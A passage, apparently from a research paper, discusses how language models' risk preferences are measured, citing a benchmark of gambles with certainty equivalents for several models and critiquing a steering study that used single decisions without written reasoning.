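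Consistent behaviour across tasks is not enough to establish a general taste for risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered unsteered models gambles over money, game tokens, computer chips and other rewards. Newer models were more consistent, mainly because they calculated expected values and ignored the setting. For an even chance of 20 tokens, the certainty equivalent was 7.6 for GPT-4.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk neutral under their procedure. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, more cautious and more sensitive to the type of decision. Steering a model that calculates expected values could disrupt its arithmetic and so change its choices on every task, which would look like a change in its general attitude to risk.

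Kocielnik and colleagues measured behaviour only through single decisions, made before the model could reason in writing or see a result. Chat models that answer this way often have unstable risk preferences even without steering. In a long task, a model's earlier statements stay in its context, so if steering made the model describe itself as bold, that description could influence its later choices. The other version of the card game, in which players turn over one card at a time and see the outcome, would be a simple way to test this.
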